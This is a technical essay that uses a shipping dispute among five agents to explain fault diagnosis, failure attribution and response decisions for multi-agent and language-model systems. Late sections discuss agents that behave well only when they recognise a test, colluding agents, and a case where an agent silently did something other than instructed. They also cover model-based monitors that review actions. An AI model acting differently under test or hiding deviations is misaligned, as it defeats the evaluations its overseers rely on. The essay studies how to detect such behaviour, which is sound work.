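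A deposit is easier to arrange. If every new carrier leaves a sum worth more than the goods in its truck, and loses it when A establishes that it took some of them, D can't profit by stealing forty units and changing its name. An honest carrier gets its money back, but the deposit makes a wrong verdict more expensive for it. If A wrongly blames an honest carrier in 3% of orders, a $10,000 deposit costs that carrier an average of $300 per order, and a careful company might refuse to work for A.

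## Having agents test one another

The statements A's owner has gathered all concern a past handover. The agents can produce new evidence by testing one another. In a test, one agent gives another a job whose correct result it already knows, then either passes the other agent or accuses it of being faulty. For example, B might count 50 units into D's truck and count them again when D delivers them to an address that B controls. But B may be faulty too, in which case its report on D could be worthless.

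We have trusted A's agent so far, but someone may have tampered with it too. We now treat it as one of five agents that may be faulty. A's owner collects the results and is the diagnoser.

### The model of Preparata, Metze and Chien

In 1966 Preparata and colleagues worked out what a diagnoser can conclude when any tester may be faulty. They assumed that a sound tester is always right, that a faulty tester may report anything, including the truth, and that at most *t* agents are faulty. *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007) also lists the condition that faults are permanent, so a faulty agent never passes a sound agent's test.

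The syndrome is the full set of test results. A set of suspects is consistent with the syndrome if no result rules out that all of them are faulty and all other agents are sound. A test arrangement is *t*-diagnosable if, whenever at most *t* agents are faulty, exactly one set of at most *t* suspects is consistent with the syndrome. The diagnoser can then identify every faulty agent.

Faulty testers may accuse each other instead of protecting each other. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) describes corrupt agents that gain by doing this, because it makes it harder for an investigator to find a truthful agent. The guarantee of a *t*-diagnosable arrangement still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the faulty testers report.

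### How many agents and tests a diagnosis needs

A diagnoser needs at least 2*t* + 1 agents. If there were only 2*t* or fewer, they could be split into two groups of at most *t*, with every agent passing the members of its own group and accusing the members of the other. Either group could be the faulty one, with its members vouching for each other and accusing the sound agents. Both explanations stay within the limit of *t* faulty agents, so the diagnoser can't tell from the syndrome which group is faulty.

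With 2*t* + 1 agents that all test one another, the diagnoser always succeeds. At most *t* agents are faulty, so at least *t* + 1 are sound, and these all pass one another. Any group of *t* + 1 agents that all pass one another has at least one sound member. A sound agent passes only sound agents, so the whole group is sound. The diagnoser can find such a group and believe what its members report about everyone else.

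Five agents therefore allow for at most two faulty ones, provided that no owner runs several of the five under false names.

Each agent also needs at least *t* testers. Suppose fewer than *t* agents test D, and all of them are faulty. Their reports on D may be false, and nobody else has tested D. The faulty agents could be the testers alone or the testers and D. Both sets contain at most *t* agents, so the test results can't show whether D is faulty.

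In *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974), Hakimi and Amin proved that these two conditions are enough if no two agents test each other. Ten tests are then enough for five agents, instead of the 20 needed for every agent to test every other. The agents form a circle and each tests the next two, so A tests B and C, B tests C and D, and so on around to E, which tests A and B.

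If some agents do test each other, the two conditions may not be enough. Consider a different set of ten tests:

- A and B test each other, and both test C.
- C tests D and E.
- D and E test each other. D also tests A, and E also tests B.

Every agent has two testers. But suppose C is faulty, along with either D or E, and that D and E accuse each other. Their only other tester is C, so the diagnoser can't tell which of the two is faulty.

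Hakimi and Amin's general theorem has a third condition that excludes such cases. With *n* agents, for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* agents must together test more than *p* agents outside the group. In the example, *p* = 1 gives groups of two, and the condition is not met because A and B together test only one agent outside their group, C. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies this condition to self-driving cars.

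Identifying the faulty agents from a syndrome can be fast if the arrangement is *t*-diagnosable. Finding a smallest set of suspects is NP-hard in general, as it was for broken coordination rules, but *t*-diagnosable arrangements have extra structure. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, credit Dahbura and Masson with a method for them whose running time grows only as *n*²·⁵.

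C and D may object to A's owner collecting the results, since A is a party to the dispute. Thulasiraman and Su also describe a method that needs no central collector. Agents forward test results to one another, and a sound agent accepts results only from agents it has tested and passed, so the results it accepts have travelled only through sound agents. This works if each agent has *t* + 1 testers, which means 15 tests for five agents and two faults.

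### Testing the carrier

A's owner can work out which tests would help before arranging any. According to *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (Liu, Hu and Gao, 2018), telling two sets of suspects apart requires an agent outside both sets to test an agent that is in exactly one of them. The tester is sound whichever set is the faulty one, so its result is reliable. The tested agent is faulty in only one of the two cases, so the result rules out one of the sets.

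The two smallest explanations for A's order are that D is faulty or that C and E both are. A and B are not faulty in either explanation. C, D and E cannot settle which explanation is right by reporting on one another, but A or B can rule one out by testing any of the three.

Suppose at most two of the five agents are faulty. There are then 16 possible sets of faulty agents, including the empty set, and the statements by C, D and E rule out all but six. The table shows what A and B could report in each case if they tested D.

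| Faulty agents | A's report on D | B's report on D |
|---|---|---|
| D | Accuses | Accuses |
| A and D | Either | Accuses |
| B and D | Accuses | Either |
| C and D | Accuses | Accuses |
| D and E | Accuses | Accuses |
| C and E | Passes | Passes |

If A accuses D, only the last explanation is ruled out, and D is faulty in all five that remain. This is true even if A is faulty. Since at most two agents are faulty and D is one of them, at least one of C and E must be sound, so 100 units were handed over and the shortage arose afterwards. A's owner still doesn't know whether a second agent is faulty.

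If A passes D, then either A and D are both faulty or C and E are. B is sound in both cases, so its test of D shows which pair is faulty. If B accuses D, the faulty pair is A and D, and if B passes D, it is C and E.

A's owner needed at most two tests because the second depended on the result of the first. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) traces this adaptive approach to Hakimi and Nakajima (1984).

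### Testing in rounds

A diagnoser may need fewer tests if it looks for one faulty agent at a time. Preparata and colleagues call an arrangement of tests sequentially *t*-diagnosable if the results always identify at least one faulty agent when between one and *t* agents are faulty. The diagnoser repairs that agent and repeats the tests until no faults are left. A's owner can't repair D but can hire another carrier instead.

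Suppose the five agents form a ring in which each tests only the next one. A passes B, B passes C, and C accuses D. If D were sound, C would be faulty for accusing it, B for passing C, and A for passing B. That would make three faulty agents, more than the limit of two, so D is faulty. Preparata and colleagues show that when one or two agents in this ring are faulty, the test results always identify at least one of them. The ring takes five tests, half as many as identifying both faulty agents at once.

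Larger rings need more agents to give the same guarantee. Seven are enough for three faults, but four faults take 10 agents and seven take 21. A few extra tests remove this problem. In A's order, A and B could also test D, so that D has three testers:

- If all three accuse D, it is faulty, because they can't all be lying.
- If at most one accuses D, it is sound. Otherwise D and the two or three agents that passed it would all be faulty.
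- If exactly two accuse D, either those two are faulty, or D and the agent that passed it are. Both faulty agents are then among A, B, C and D, so E is sound.

In the last two cases, the diagnoser starts from the agent it now knows to be sound and follows the ring until one agent accuses the next. Every agent up to that point is sound, so the accusation is true. In general this takes *n* + 2*t* − 2 tests, compared with *nt* to find all the faulty agents at once. For 14 agents with up to six faults, that is 24 tests instead of 84.

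Testing in rounds still requires at least 2*t* + 1 agents. It also takes longer, and Ahlswede and Aydinian point out that it usually assumes no new faults appear during testing. That is hard to guarantee in an open system, because a replacement carrier may be faulty too. In *(t, k)-Diagnosable System*, Araki and Shibata offer a compromise that guarantees finding at least *k* faulty agents per round, so the diagnoser can choose between more tests and more rounds.

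### Settling for a short list

A short list that contains every culprit may be enough for A's owner, who can avoid everyone on it. Thulasiraman and Su call an arrangement *t*/*s*-diagnosable if, whenever at most *t* agents are faulty, it can produce a list of at most *s* agents that includes all the faulty ones. They report that allowing a list of up to *t* agents can double the number of faults an arrangement can handle with the same number of tests per agent.

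A list helps when all of an agent's testers are faulty. A full diagnosis has to establish whether that agent is faulty, which may be impossible, but a list can include it without settling that. If each agent exchanges tests with five others, a full diagnosis can handle at most five faults. *Equal relation between the extra connectivity and pessimistic diagnosability* (2017) gives a formula under which a list can handle eight in suitable networks where no two agents that test each other share a third testing partner. However, a sound agent on the list may lose A's business because its testers were faulty.

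In *Corruption Detection on Networks*, Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) accept leaving a few agents unidentified instead. They prove that if most agents are truthful, there are networks in which the diagnoser can classify almost all agents correctly, with each agent taking part in only a fixed number of tests regardless of the network's size. Identifying every faulty agent would take more tests per agent as the number of faults increased. Accepting a few unidentified agents suits a market with thousands of carriers better than a dispute among five companies, where the agent left unclassified might be D.

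### Comparing two agents' answers

A tester that doesn't know the correct result of a job can give the same job to two agents and compare their answers. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, a faulty comparer may report anything, but a sound one reports a match only if both agents are sound. This assumes that two faulty agents never give the same wrong answer.

The assumption would settle A's order. C and E both say 100, so a sound comparer would judge them sound and D faulty. But C and E may be colluding or relying on the same source. Thulasiraman and Su describe a weaker version, in which a sound agent and a faulty one always disagree but two faulty agents may agree. C and E are then either both sound or both faulty, so D could be sound or faulty.

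It also matters which agents A compares. Comparing C with D can't show whether the fault lies with D or with C and E, because one of the pair is faulty under either explanation, so they should disagree either way. A could instead have B and D count the same new load. B is sound under both explanations, so whether the counts match shows whether D is sound.

*Hybrid fault diagnosis capability analysis of highly connected graphs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2020) gives the general rule for the stricter version. The comparer must be outside both sets of suspects. It must compare either an agent in exactly one set with an agent in neither, as A does with D and B, or two agents that are in the same set and not in the other, such as C and E. The second kind of comparison is useless if faulty agents can agree on a wrong answer.

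### When sound testers make mistakes

A sound tester may still accuse a sound agent or pass a faulty one. These errors affect A's test of D in opposite ways. The table again assumes that at most two of the five agents are faulty.

| Possible error | If A accuses D | If A passes D |
|---|---|---|
| None | D is faulty | A and D are faulty, or C and E are |
| A sound tester accuses a sound agent | All six explanations remain | A and D are faulty, or C and E are |
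| A faulty agent passes a sound tester's test | D is faulty | All six explanations remain |

False accusations are common when a test has a time limit, because a sound agent may just be slow. Duarte and colleagues therefore treat an accusation as only a suspicion, as PeerReview does with unanswered challenges, but they treat a pass as always correct. If A passes D and B then accuses D, A's owner can't conclude that A and D are faulty, because B may not have waited long enough.

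Extra agents can make up for a limited number of mistakes by sound testers. Suppose *n* agents, at most *t* of them faulty, all test one another, and at most *e* sound testers get the result wrong for each agent. A sound agent then receives at most *t* + *e* accusations, *t* from faulty testers and *e* by mistake. A faulty agent receives at least *n* − *t* − *e*, because at least *n* − *t* sound agents test it and at most *e* of them miss the fault. The diagnoser can therefore tell faulty agents from sound ones by counting accusations if *n* is at least 2*t* + 2*e* + 1. With at most one mistake per agent tested, this method needs five agents to identify one faulty agent and seven to identify two.

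If nobody can limit the number of mistakes, the diagnoser has to work with probabilities. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, do this for the software that lets a self-driving car recognise its surroundings. They treat each module as a black box and compare outputs, such as the obstacles found by a camera and by a laser scanner. If a test detects a fault in agent *i* with probability *dᵢ* and raises a false alarm about it with probability *aᵢ*, their model gives:

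*P*(pass) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*) over the faulty agents × ∏ (1 − *aᵢ*) over the sound agents

Suppose a comparison detects 90% of faults and has a 5% false-alarm rate for each agent. Two sound agents then fail the comparison about 10% of the time, and two faulty agents pass it 1% of the time. The 1% figure assumes independent errors, so it is too low if C and E both read the packing list. Antonante and colleagues give a similar example, in which two classifiers trained on similar data give the same wrong label.

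In realistic simulated driving scenarios with Baidu's Apollo software, the method detected faults early enough to stop the car before an accident. But there was no incentive to hide faults in that setting, and the designers could measure the error rates in advance. A's owner would have to estimate those rates from past tests of carriers whose condition it later learned.

Thulasiraman and Su also report that when faults strike at random, slightly more than log *n* comparisons per agent are enough to classify every agent correctly with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. A can't rely on this result if an owner chooses which agents to corrupt.

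### Faults that come and go

If D loses goods only on some trips, it can pass a sound tester's test, so a pass no longer clears it. An accusation by a sound tester is still reliable. *Diagnosable Systems for Intermittent Faults* (Mallela and Masson, 1978) gives the conditions for diagnosing such faults.

Intermittent faults can be much harder to diagnose than permanent ones, even in a small system. *Intermittent/Transient Faults in Computer Systems* (Masson, 1980) gives an example in which seven units each test three others, and three adjacent units are faulty. If the faults are permanent, only the nine tests by the faulty units have unpredictable results. This gives 2⁹, or 512, possible syndromes (sets of test results), and each is enough to identify the three faulty units. If two of the three faults are intermittent, the results of five tests by fault-free units also become unpredictable.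 There are then 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible syndromes, and about 95% of them are useless for diagnosis.

The usual remedy is to repeat the tests and record an accusation if the tester accuses the agent in any round. Nikolova (1991), in *System-Level Hybrid Fault Diagnosability with General Test Invalidation*, considers systems in which every unit tests every other. The limit of 2*t* + 1 still holds in these systems with intermittent faults. If the diagnoser waits until the combined results fit the model, the diagnosis is never wrong, but it may miss a unit that hasn't yet misbehaved during a test.

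Suppose D loses goods on one trip in five, independently of earlier trips. Ten test deliveries would fail to reveal the fault 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If D behaves well only when it recognises a test, even a thousand tests may not reveal it.

Repeating tests is also risky if sound testers make mistakes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound tester that tests a sound agent ten times accuses it at least once in 40% of cases. Under the rule that one accusation is enough, A's owner would convict many sound carriers. The owner would have to compare the number of accusations with the number expected for a sound carrier.

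### Missing tests

An agent may refuse a test, or the result may never arrive. Wei and colleagues calculate how many faulty agents a diagnoser can still identify when tests are missing. Suppose at least *t* agents must be removed to disconnect a network. If the network loses any *h* links, each carrying tests in both directions, the diagnoser can still identify up to *t* − *h* faulty agents, provided the network has at least 2(*t* − *h*) + 1 agents.

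Spare tests can make up for some of these losses. If A, B, C, D and E all test one another, *t* in this rule is four, although tests among five agents can never guarantee finding more than two faults. A's owner can therefore lose any two links and still identify two faulty agents. A third loss may reduce the guarantee to one. In the ten-test circle, losing a single test has the same effect, because it leaves an agent with only one tester.

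This guarantee holds for the worst possible choice of links, so it also covers D choosing which testers to refuse. It doesn't use the refusal as evidence. A contract could require carriers to accept tests, which would make refusing one a fault that anyone could see.

### Work without a clear right answer

Counting pallets has a correct answer, but much of the work language-model agents do has none. Two honest inspectors may disagree about whether a dented unit counts as delivered. If neither answer is wrong under the contract, the assumption that sound testers are always right is meaningless, so the bound of 2*t* + 1 guarantees nothing. Adding testers would only show which opinion is more popular. A's owner can still test the parts of the job for which the contract fixes an answer, but a carrier that passes might judge poorly on the rest.

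*ProbeAgent* starts from a task with a known solution and builds a new task with its own instructions, environment and checker. Before using the new task to judge an agent, it checks that the known solution passes and that doing nothing fails. B could check its test delivery in the same way, by sending a load with a driver it trusts and then leaving a loaded truck at the gate. If the trusted driver fails or the parked truck passes, B can't use the test to judge D.

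A language-model agent may give different results on the same job, even when the job has a clear answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical methods for tolerating faulty agents assume predictable, checkable behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty agents. Neither assumption is safe here, and one compromised agent may infect others during the tests.

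A's owner can handle unpredictable results by defining soundness as a success rate. Suppose sound carriers complete 95% of test deliveries and faulty ones complete 70%. If the owner passes every carrier that completes at least 17 of 20 deliveries, the owner will wrongly fail about 2% of the sound carriers and wrongly pass about 11% of the faulty ones, assuming the deliveries are independent. This method requires 20 deliveries to replace a single test in the original model.

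If D fails its deliveries, A's owner has a reason to replace D but no proof that it stole anything. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) likewise assumes that agents can't tell a peer's mistakes from deliberate manipulation.

### Trials with language-model agents

Researchers don't yet appear to have published a trial in which language-model agents test one another and a diagnoser identifies the faulty ones from the syndrome. The closest experiments use a tester that everyone trusts, so they avoid the main difficulty that Preparata and colleagues addressed.

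*AgentProv* (2026) tests whether a provider is running the model it claims to run by comparing which tools agents choose. In one experiment with 12 models, it accepted all 12 comparisons of a model with itself and rejected all 66 pairs of different models. Replacing the tools' names with random ones or rewording their descriptions changed none of these decisions. In another experiment, it also rejected substitute models that were told to imitate the original, including some that were given examples of the original's choices.

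Comparison testing can therefore work on language models even though their output varies, at least for telling models apart. But two carriers that both work properly may run on different models and choose different tools, so a mismatch between them wouldn't show that either was faulty. As with replay, a match wouldn't rule out that a carrier's owner had told it to divert goods.

*GroupGuard* (2026) looks for colluding agents by monitoring a group for suspicious behaviour, then giving the suspects multiple-choice questions whose options range from harmless to malicious. To choose the questions, it simulates agents already labelled malicious or harmless and looks for questions on which the two groups' average scores differ most. The test therefore depends on how well the simulated attackers resemble the real ones. For example, A's owner could prepare a question that exposes every simulated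 thief and still learn nothing from D's answer, if D steals for a reason the simulation didn't include.

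## Confirming a suspect and deciding what to do

Suppose the tests point to D. A's owner can now trust A's agent again, but still doesn't know whether D lost these particular 40 units. To test whether D was the cause, A has to intervene by changing one thing, keeping the rest the same and seeing whether the outcome changes.

### Changing one thing at a time

A can correct one agent's output and let the order continue from there. If A's own clerk counts 100 units onto D's truck at C's gate, nobody can dispute how much D started with. If only 60 arrive, the other 40 disappeared after the handover, whatever C and E say. If all 100 arrive, D handled this load properly, though it may not do so every time.

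A can also replace D with another carrier, G, and keep C and E. The comparison would be misleading if C packs short only when D is driving, because D will get the blame, or if A gives G the easy routes. A can prevent both by tossing a coin to choose the carrier after C has sealed the pallets.

Jobs with a known answer, such as B's test deliveries, don't involve C or E at all. A then learns how D handles a test load, which may differ from how D handles an ordinary one.

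All three interventions show what D tends to do, but A may also want to know what D did with this load. Suppose a fifth of all loads arrive short whether D or G carries them. Thieves may be raiding, on certain nights, a depot that both carriers use, in which case this load would have arrived short with G too. Or each carrier may be careless with a fifth of its loads, in which case G would probably have delivered this one in full. Swapping carriers gives the same result in both cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention but different results for what would have happened in a past case. Interventions are therefore better evidence about whom to hire next than about who owes A for the missing units.

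### Corrections that a model only imagines

The textbook defines a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened, in three steps. Abduction adjusts the unknown background conditions to fit what was observed, action makes the hypothetical change, and prediction works out the result under those same background conditions.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines these steps into a single prompt for a language model that reads a failed trace. For A's order, the model might infer that E mistook the packing list for a count, replace the certificate with a real count, and predict the next three to five turns. It then names the earliest step whose correction it predicts would save the run. On the Who&When benchmark, the prompt found the decisive step in 47.5% of failures from systems assembled by an algorithm and 29.3% from the hand-built system, compared with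 16.7% and 12.1% for a plain prompt. Without the prediction step, accuracy fell to 40.3% and 17.2%.

However, the method is fragile. Removing the step numbers cut its accuracy on the assembled systems from 47.5% to 17.8%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method with six other models, and it averaged only 21.0% and 8.3%. The paper's own method, which also uses imagined corrections but first maps which steps depend on which, averaged 44.8% and 20.7%.

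Some methods run some corrections and only predict the outcome of others. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, had a model propose three small corrections for each candidate step and counted the step as responsible if any of them turned failure into success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But they ran the corrected version only on programming tasks, and had a model predict the outcome on the other three sets of tasks.

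Accepting one success in three attempts would also be risky when agents' results vary. If a run has a 20% chance of succeeding without any correction, at least one of three runs will succeed 49% of the time.

### Rerunning from the suspect step

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a suspicion by restoring the state saved just before the suspect step, editing a message or plan, and letting the agents continue. It runs each edit three times. The edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at web and research tasks into successes, and 49% of those at school mathematics.

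A failed rescue doesn't always clear the suspect, because the agent may not have carried out the new instruction. In one case, the program attributed the failure to a browsing agent not opening a file. The agent then opened the file as instructed and the task still failed, which refuted the suspicion. In another, the program told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down once. Ma and colleagues call such results inconclusive. They made up 58% to 67% of results on the two harder sets of tasks. A would face the same problem if it told D to take a different route and the load still arrived short, because D might have ignored the instruction.

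A successful rescue can also mislead, because the agents might have succeeded on a second try anyway. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 54 successful runs three times without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. In another case, a plain rerun gave the accepted answer to a question about snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago, but the agents had guessed it from general weather patterns. They still had not found the data whose absence caused the original failure.

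Luan and colleagues reduce this variation by holding everything before the suspect step fixed. Their program records each request to a model or tool along with the reply. To replay a run, it restarts the system, checks each new request against the record and returns the old reply, stopping if a request doesn't match. At the suspect step it switches to live replies. The original failure recurred in 81% of these replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns. It did not recur every time, partly because the outside world had changed. In one case, a website refused a request it had originally answered. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates deciding which reconstructed runs are faithful enough to analyse from deciding who caused the failure.

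One targeted edit at a step with visible symptoms repaired 20.2% of 536 failures, compared with 6.9% for up to three complete reruns and 3.7% for one edit at a random step.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, borrow the placebo from medicine. They replace the suspect action and let the agent continue five times. Then they restore the same state, replay the agent's original action, and let it continue five more times. The score is:

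*share of successes with the new action* − *share of successes with the original action*

In one run, an agent handling late deliveries for an online shop failed to send a customer a complete email. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure proposed an email that led to success in all five continuations. Replaying the original email succeeded once, so these models scored +80 points. An eighth model instead changed a refund one step earlier. None of the continuations with its change succeeded, while three with the original refund did, so its correction scored −60.

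Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points. Replaying the original action at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, which shows how much credit a diagnosis could get for luck. For five of the failures, no model's correction worked, and some failures may need more than one correction.

Another kind of rerun, used by Shah (2026) in *Causal Agent Replay*, needs no proposed correction. The agent makes the same decision again, and Shah measures how often the outcome improves. However, every later step also runs again. If B places the order again, C packs again and D drives again, so B may appear to matter only because D got a second chance. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference.

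### What an open system rules out

Most of these methods need access that C and D will not give.

| Intervention | What it requires | Whether A can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a correction | A trace | Yes, but a false trace gives a false answer |
| Rerun from a suspect step | Restoring every agent's state, or replaying recorded replies | Only with its own agent |
| Swap the model inside an agent | Control of the agent's software | No |
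| Swap the whole agent | A choice of whom to hire | Yes |
| Start from a known load | A trusted count at the gate | Yes, if the contract allows it |

Ma and colleagues could not use published message logs because these lacked the information needed to restart the agents. They also had to modify both agent frameworks they used. Shah leaves out real tools with side effects, and a delivery is a side effect. Nobody can return the truck to C's gate on the same morning, so A can't rerun the order that failed, though it can repeat the order with one change.

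### How many runs are enough

Suppose sound carriers deliver 10% of orders short, and A suspects that D delivers 30% short. A few orders aren't enough to tell whether A is right. A sound carrier would deliver five orders in a row complete 59% of the time, but a carrier as faulty as A suspects would still do so 17% of the time.

With 25 deliveries, A could conclude that D is faulty if at least six arrive short. This rule correctly identifies 81% of faulty carriers and misjudges 3% of sound ones. If A applies the rule to 20 sound carriers, it has a 49% chance of misjudging at least one. To bring both kinds of error below 5% for each carrier, A needs 41 deliveries and a threshold of eight short ones.

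A needs more deliveries if it doesn't already know the normal rate and has to measure it with G. For failure rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual estimate of the number of deliveries by each carrier is:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. With rates of 30% and 10%, this gives 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59 deliveries by each carrier. With rates of 20% and 10%, it gives nearly 200.

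A can also update its suspicion after every delivery. A faulty D delivers short 30% of the time and a working D 10%, so each short delivery triples the odds that D is faulty. Each complete delivery multiplies those odds by 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). If A starts with a suspicion of 30%, two short deliveries in a row raise it to 79%, and five complete ones lower it to 11%. These figures assume that deliveries are independent, so they would be wrong if thieves raided the depot for a week and then stopped.

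Published experiments use few reruns per failure because they average over many failures. When Canale and Soulis had one model diagnose all 62 failures a second time, its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its scores on individual failures changed by an average of 21 points. A has only one carrier to judge, so it can't rely on an average.

### Agents that behave differently under test

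More deliveries don't help if D recognises them as tests. Suppose a faulty D recognises 80% of A's tests and handles those as carefully as a sound carrier would. It delivers short on 10% of the tests it recognises and 30% of the rest, or 14% overall. The rule for 25 deliveries then catches it 13% of the time instead of 81%.

D can behave differently during a test without planning to deceive. A driver may take more care when someone is watching, and a language-model agent may act differently because a test looks different from ordinary work. The reason hardly matters for A's decision, which depends on how D handles ordinary orders.

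A should therefore test D on ordinary orders. It can choose some at random, have someone count the load at the gate, and not tell D about the check until after delivery. It can then compare these with deliveries that D knew were tests. If D does clearly worse when it doesn't know it is being tested, announced tests overstate its reliability. But A needs dozens of deliveries of each kind to be sure of the difference.

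If D behaves well whenever it thinks it might be under test, A can also make any order a possible test. As long as D can't tell which orders are tests, it has a reason to deliver every load in full. This protects A's goods even if A never finds out whether D is honest, but it stops working as soon as D learns to recognise the orders that A doesn't check.

### Failures with several causes

Suppose the evidence instead supports the other explanation, in which C packed 60 units and E certified 100 without counting. Correcting either agent would have saved the order. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have done so, which is C's. Shah's rule selects the latest step at which the order could still be saved, which is E's. Canale and Soulis would accept either repair, and they warn that a repair can work without being made where the failure began.

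Language-model agents can also share the fault for a failure. In one run that Ma and colleagues examined, the lead agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues doubted the expert labels in 14 of 29 runs, five of them because of this kind of ambiguity between agents.

Testing one agent at a time gives odd totals. If a failure needs two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each agent appears fully responsible. If either mistake is enough, correcting one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by defining an agent's degree of responsibility as:

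1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so *k* is 5 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

C and E each have a responsibility of 1, because the order depended on both. C's earlier mistake doesn't reduce E's responsibility. Now suppose a second inspector had also missed the shortage, and B stops a truck only if both inspectors object. E's objection alone would have changed nothing, so its responsibility falls to 1/2.

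These numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. The Shapley value does give shares. If the mistakes are added one at a time, an agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which adding its mistake makes the failure happen.

| Situation | Measure | C | E | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | Responsibility | 1 | 1 | – |
| One inspector | Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
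| Two inspectors, and both must object | Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two inspectors, and both must object | Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values, estimated from reruns, to measure how much each agent influenced a team's result. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples. In one, where two steps had to fail together and a third was irrelevant, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the correct values. A can calculate the shares in the table without reruns because they follow from the rule for stopping a truck.

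How responsible each agent is also depends on how A describes the failure. In the earlier case where C packs 80 units and D removes 20, each has a responsibility of 1/2 for the incomplete order. But each is fully responsible for the total being as low as 60, because 80 would have arrived if either had done its job. Charging each company for 20 units avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues instead pick the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most, but here the two mistakes would tie.

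Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew when it acted. If E knew that one load in ten was short and certified this one without looking, its blame is 0.1. If C packed 60 units on purpose, knowing that E never counts, its blame is 1. A may therefore want to retrain or replace E but stop buying from C.

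### Choosing a response

A rarely becomes certain, so it has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Suppose expelling a sound carrier costs A 60, in thousands of dollars, and keeping a faulty one costs 40. If *p* is the probability that D is faulty, expelling D costs 60(1 − *p*) on average and keeping it costs 40*p*. Expelling is cheaper when:

40*p* > 60(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

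With the rates invented earlier for a contract without leniency, an admission raised A's suspicion of D to 68% and a denial left it at 29%, so A would expel D after an admission and keep D after a denial. The threshold depends on the costs. If the loads were urgent medicines and keeping a faulty carrier cost 240, A should expel D when its suspicion is above 20%.

The calculation assumes that D's replacement is not faulty. If a fifth of new carriers are faulty, expelling a faulty D still leaves A with an average loss of 8, and the threshold rises to 65%.

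A also has cheaper choices than expulsion. Suppose that giving D smaller loads costs 3 and halves the loss from a faulty carrier to 20, while counting every load at the gate costs 8 and cuts the loss to 10. The average costs are then:

| Response | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep D as before | **4** | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| Give D smaller loads | 5 | **9** | 15 | 19 |
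| Count every load | 9 | 11 | **14** | 16 |
| Expel D | 54 | 42 | 24 | **12** |

When A's suspicion of D is 60%, keeping D costs the same as expelling it, and counting every load costs much less than either. With these options available, A should expel D only if its suspicion is above about 74%. Counting also produces evidence that will soon raise or lower A's suspicion.

For software agents, closer checking can mean having another model review each action that can't be undone. Canale and Soulis tested this on runs whose outcome the reviewing model didn't know. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate of runs that were heading for failure by 45.5 points, and interfered with only 2 of 25 runs that were going well. A model that explains failures well isn't necessarily a good reviewer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards, but only +30.6 when it had to step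 in as they happened. A can't review D's actions this way, but it can hold back payment until it has counted the goods.

Another test is worth running if its result could change the decision. At a suspicion of 60%, A's average loss from deciding whether to keep or expel D is 24 without the 25-delivery test and about 5 with it. If D spots 80% of the tests, the loss falls only to about 22. A should therefore find out whether D can recognise a test before running a long series of them.

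The same thresholds apply to C and E. If A believes there is a 60% chance that only D is faulty and a 40% chance that C and E both are, then C and E are each 40% likely to be faulty. At the costs in the table, A should count D's loads and place smaller orders with C. A doesn't need to punish E yet, but it should stop relying on E's certificates.

### What the accused can contest

A's owner is a party to the dispute, and the cost of 60 covers only A's losses. A wrongly expelled carrier loses business and perhaps its reputation, and A has little reason to count those losses. D should therefore have a chance to answer before A expels it. A can start smaller loads and extra counts at once, because they are easy to reverse.

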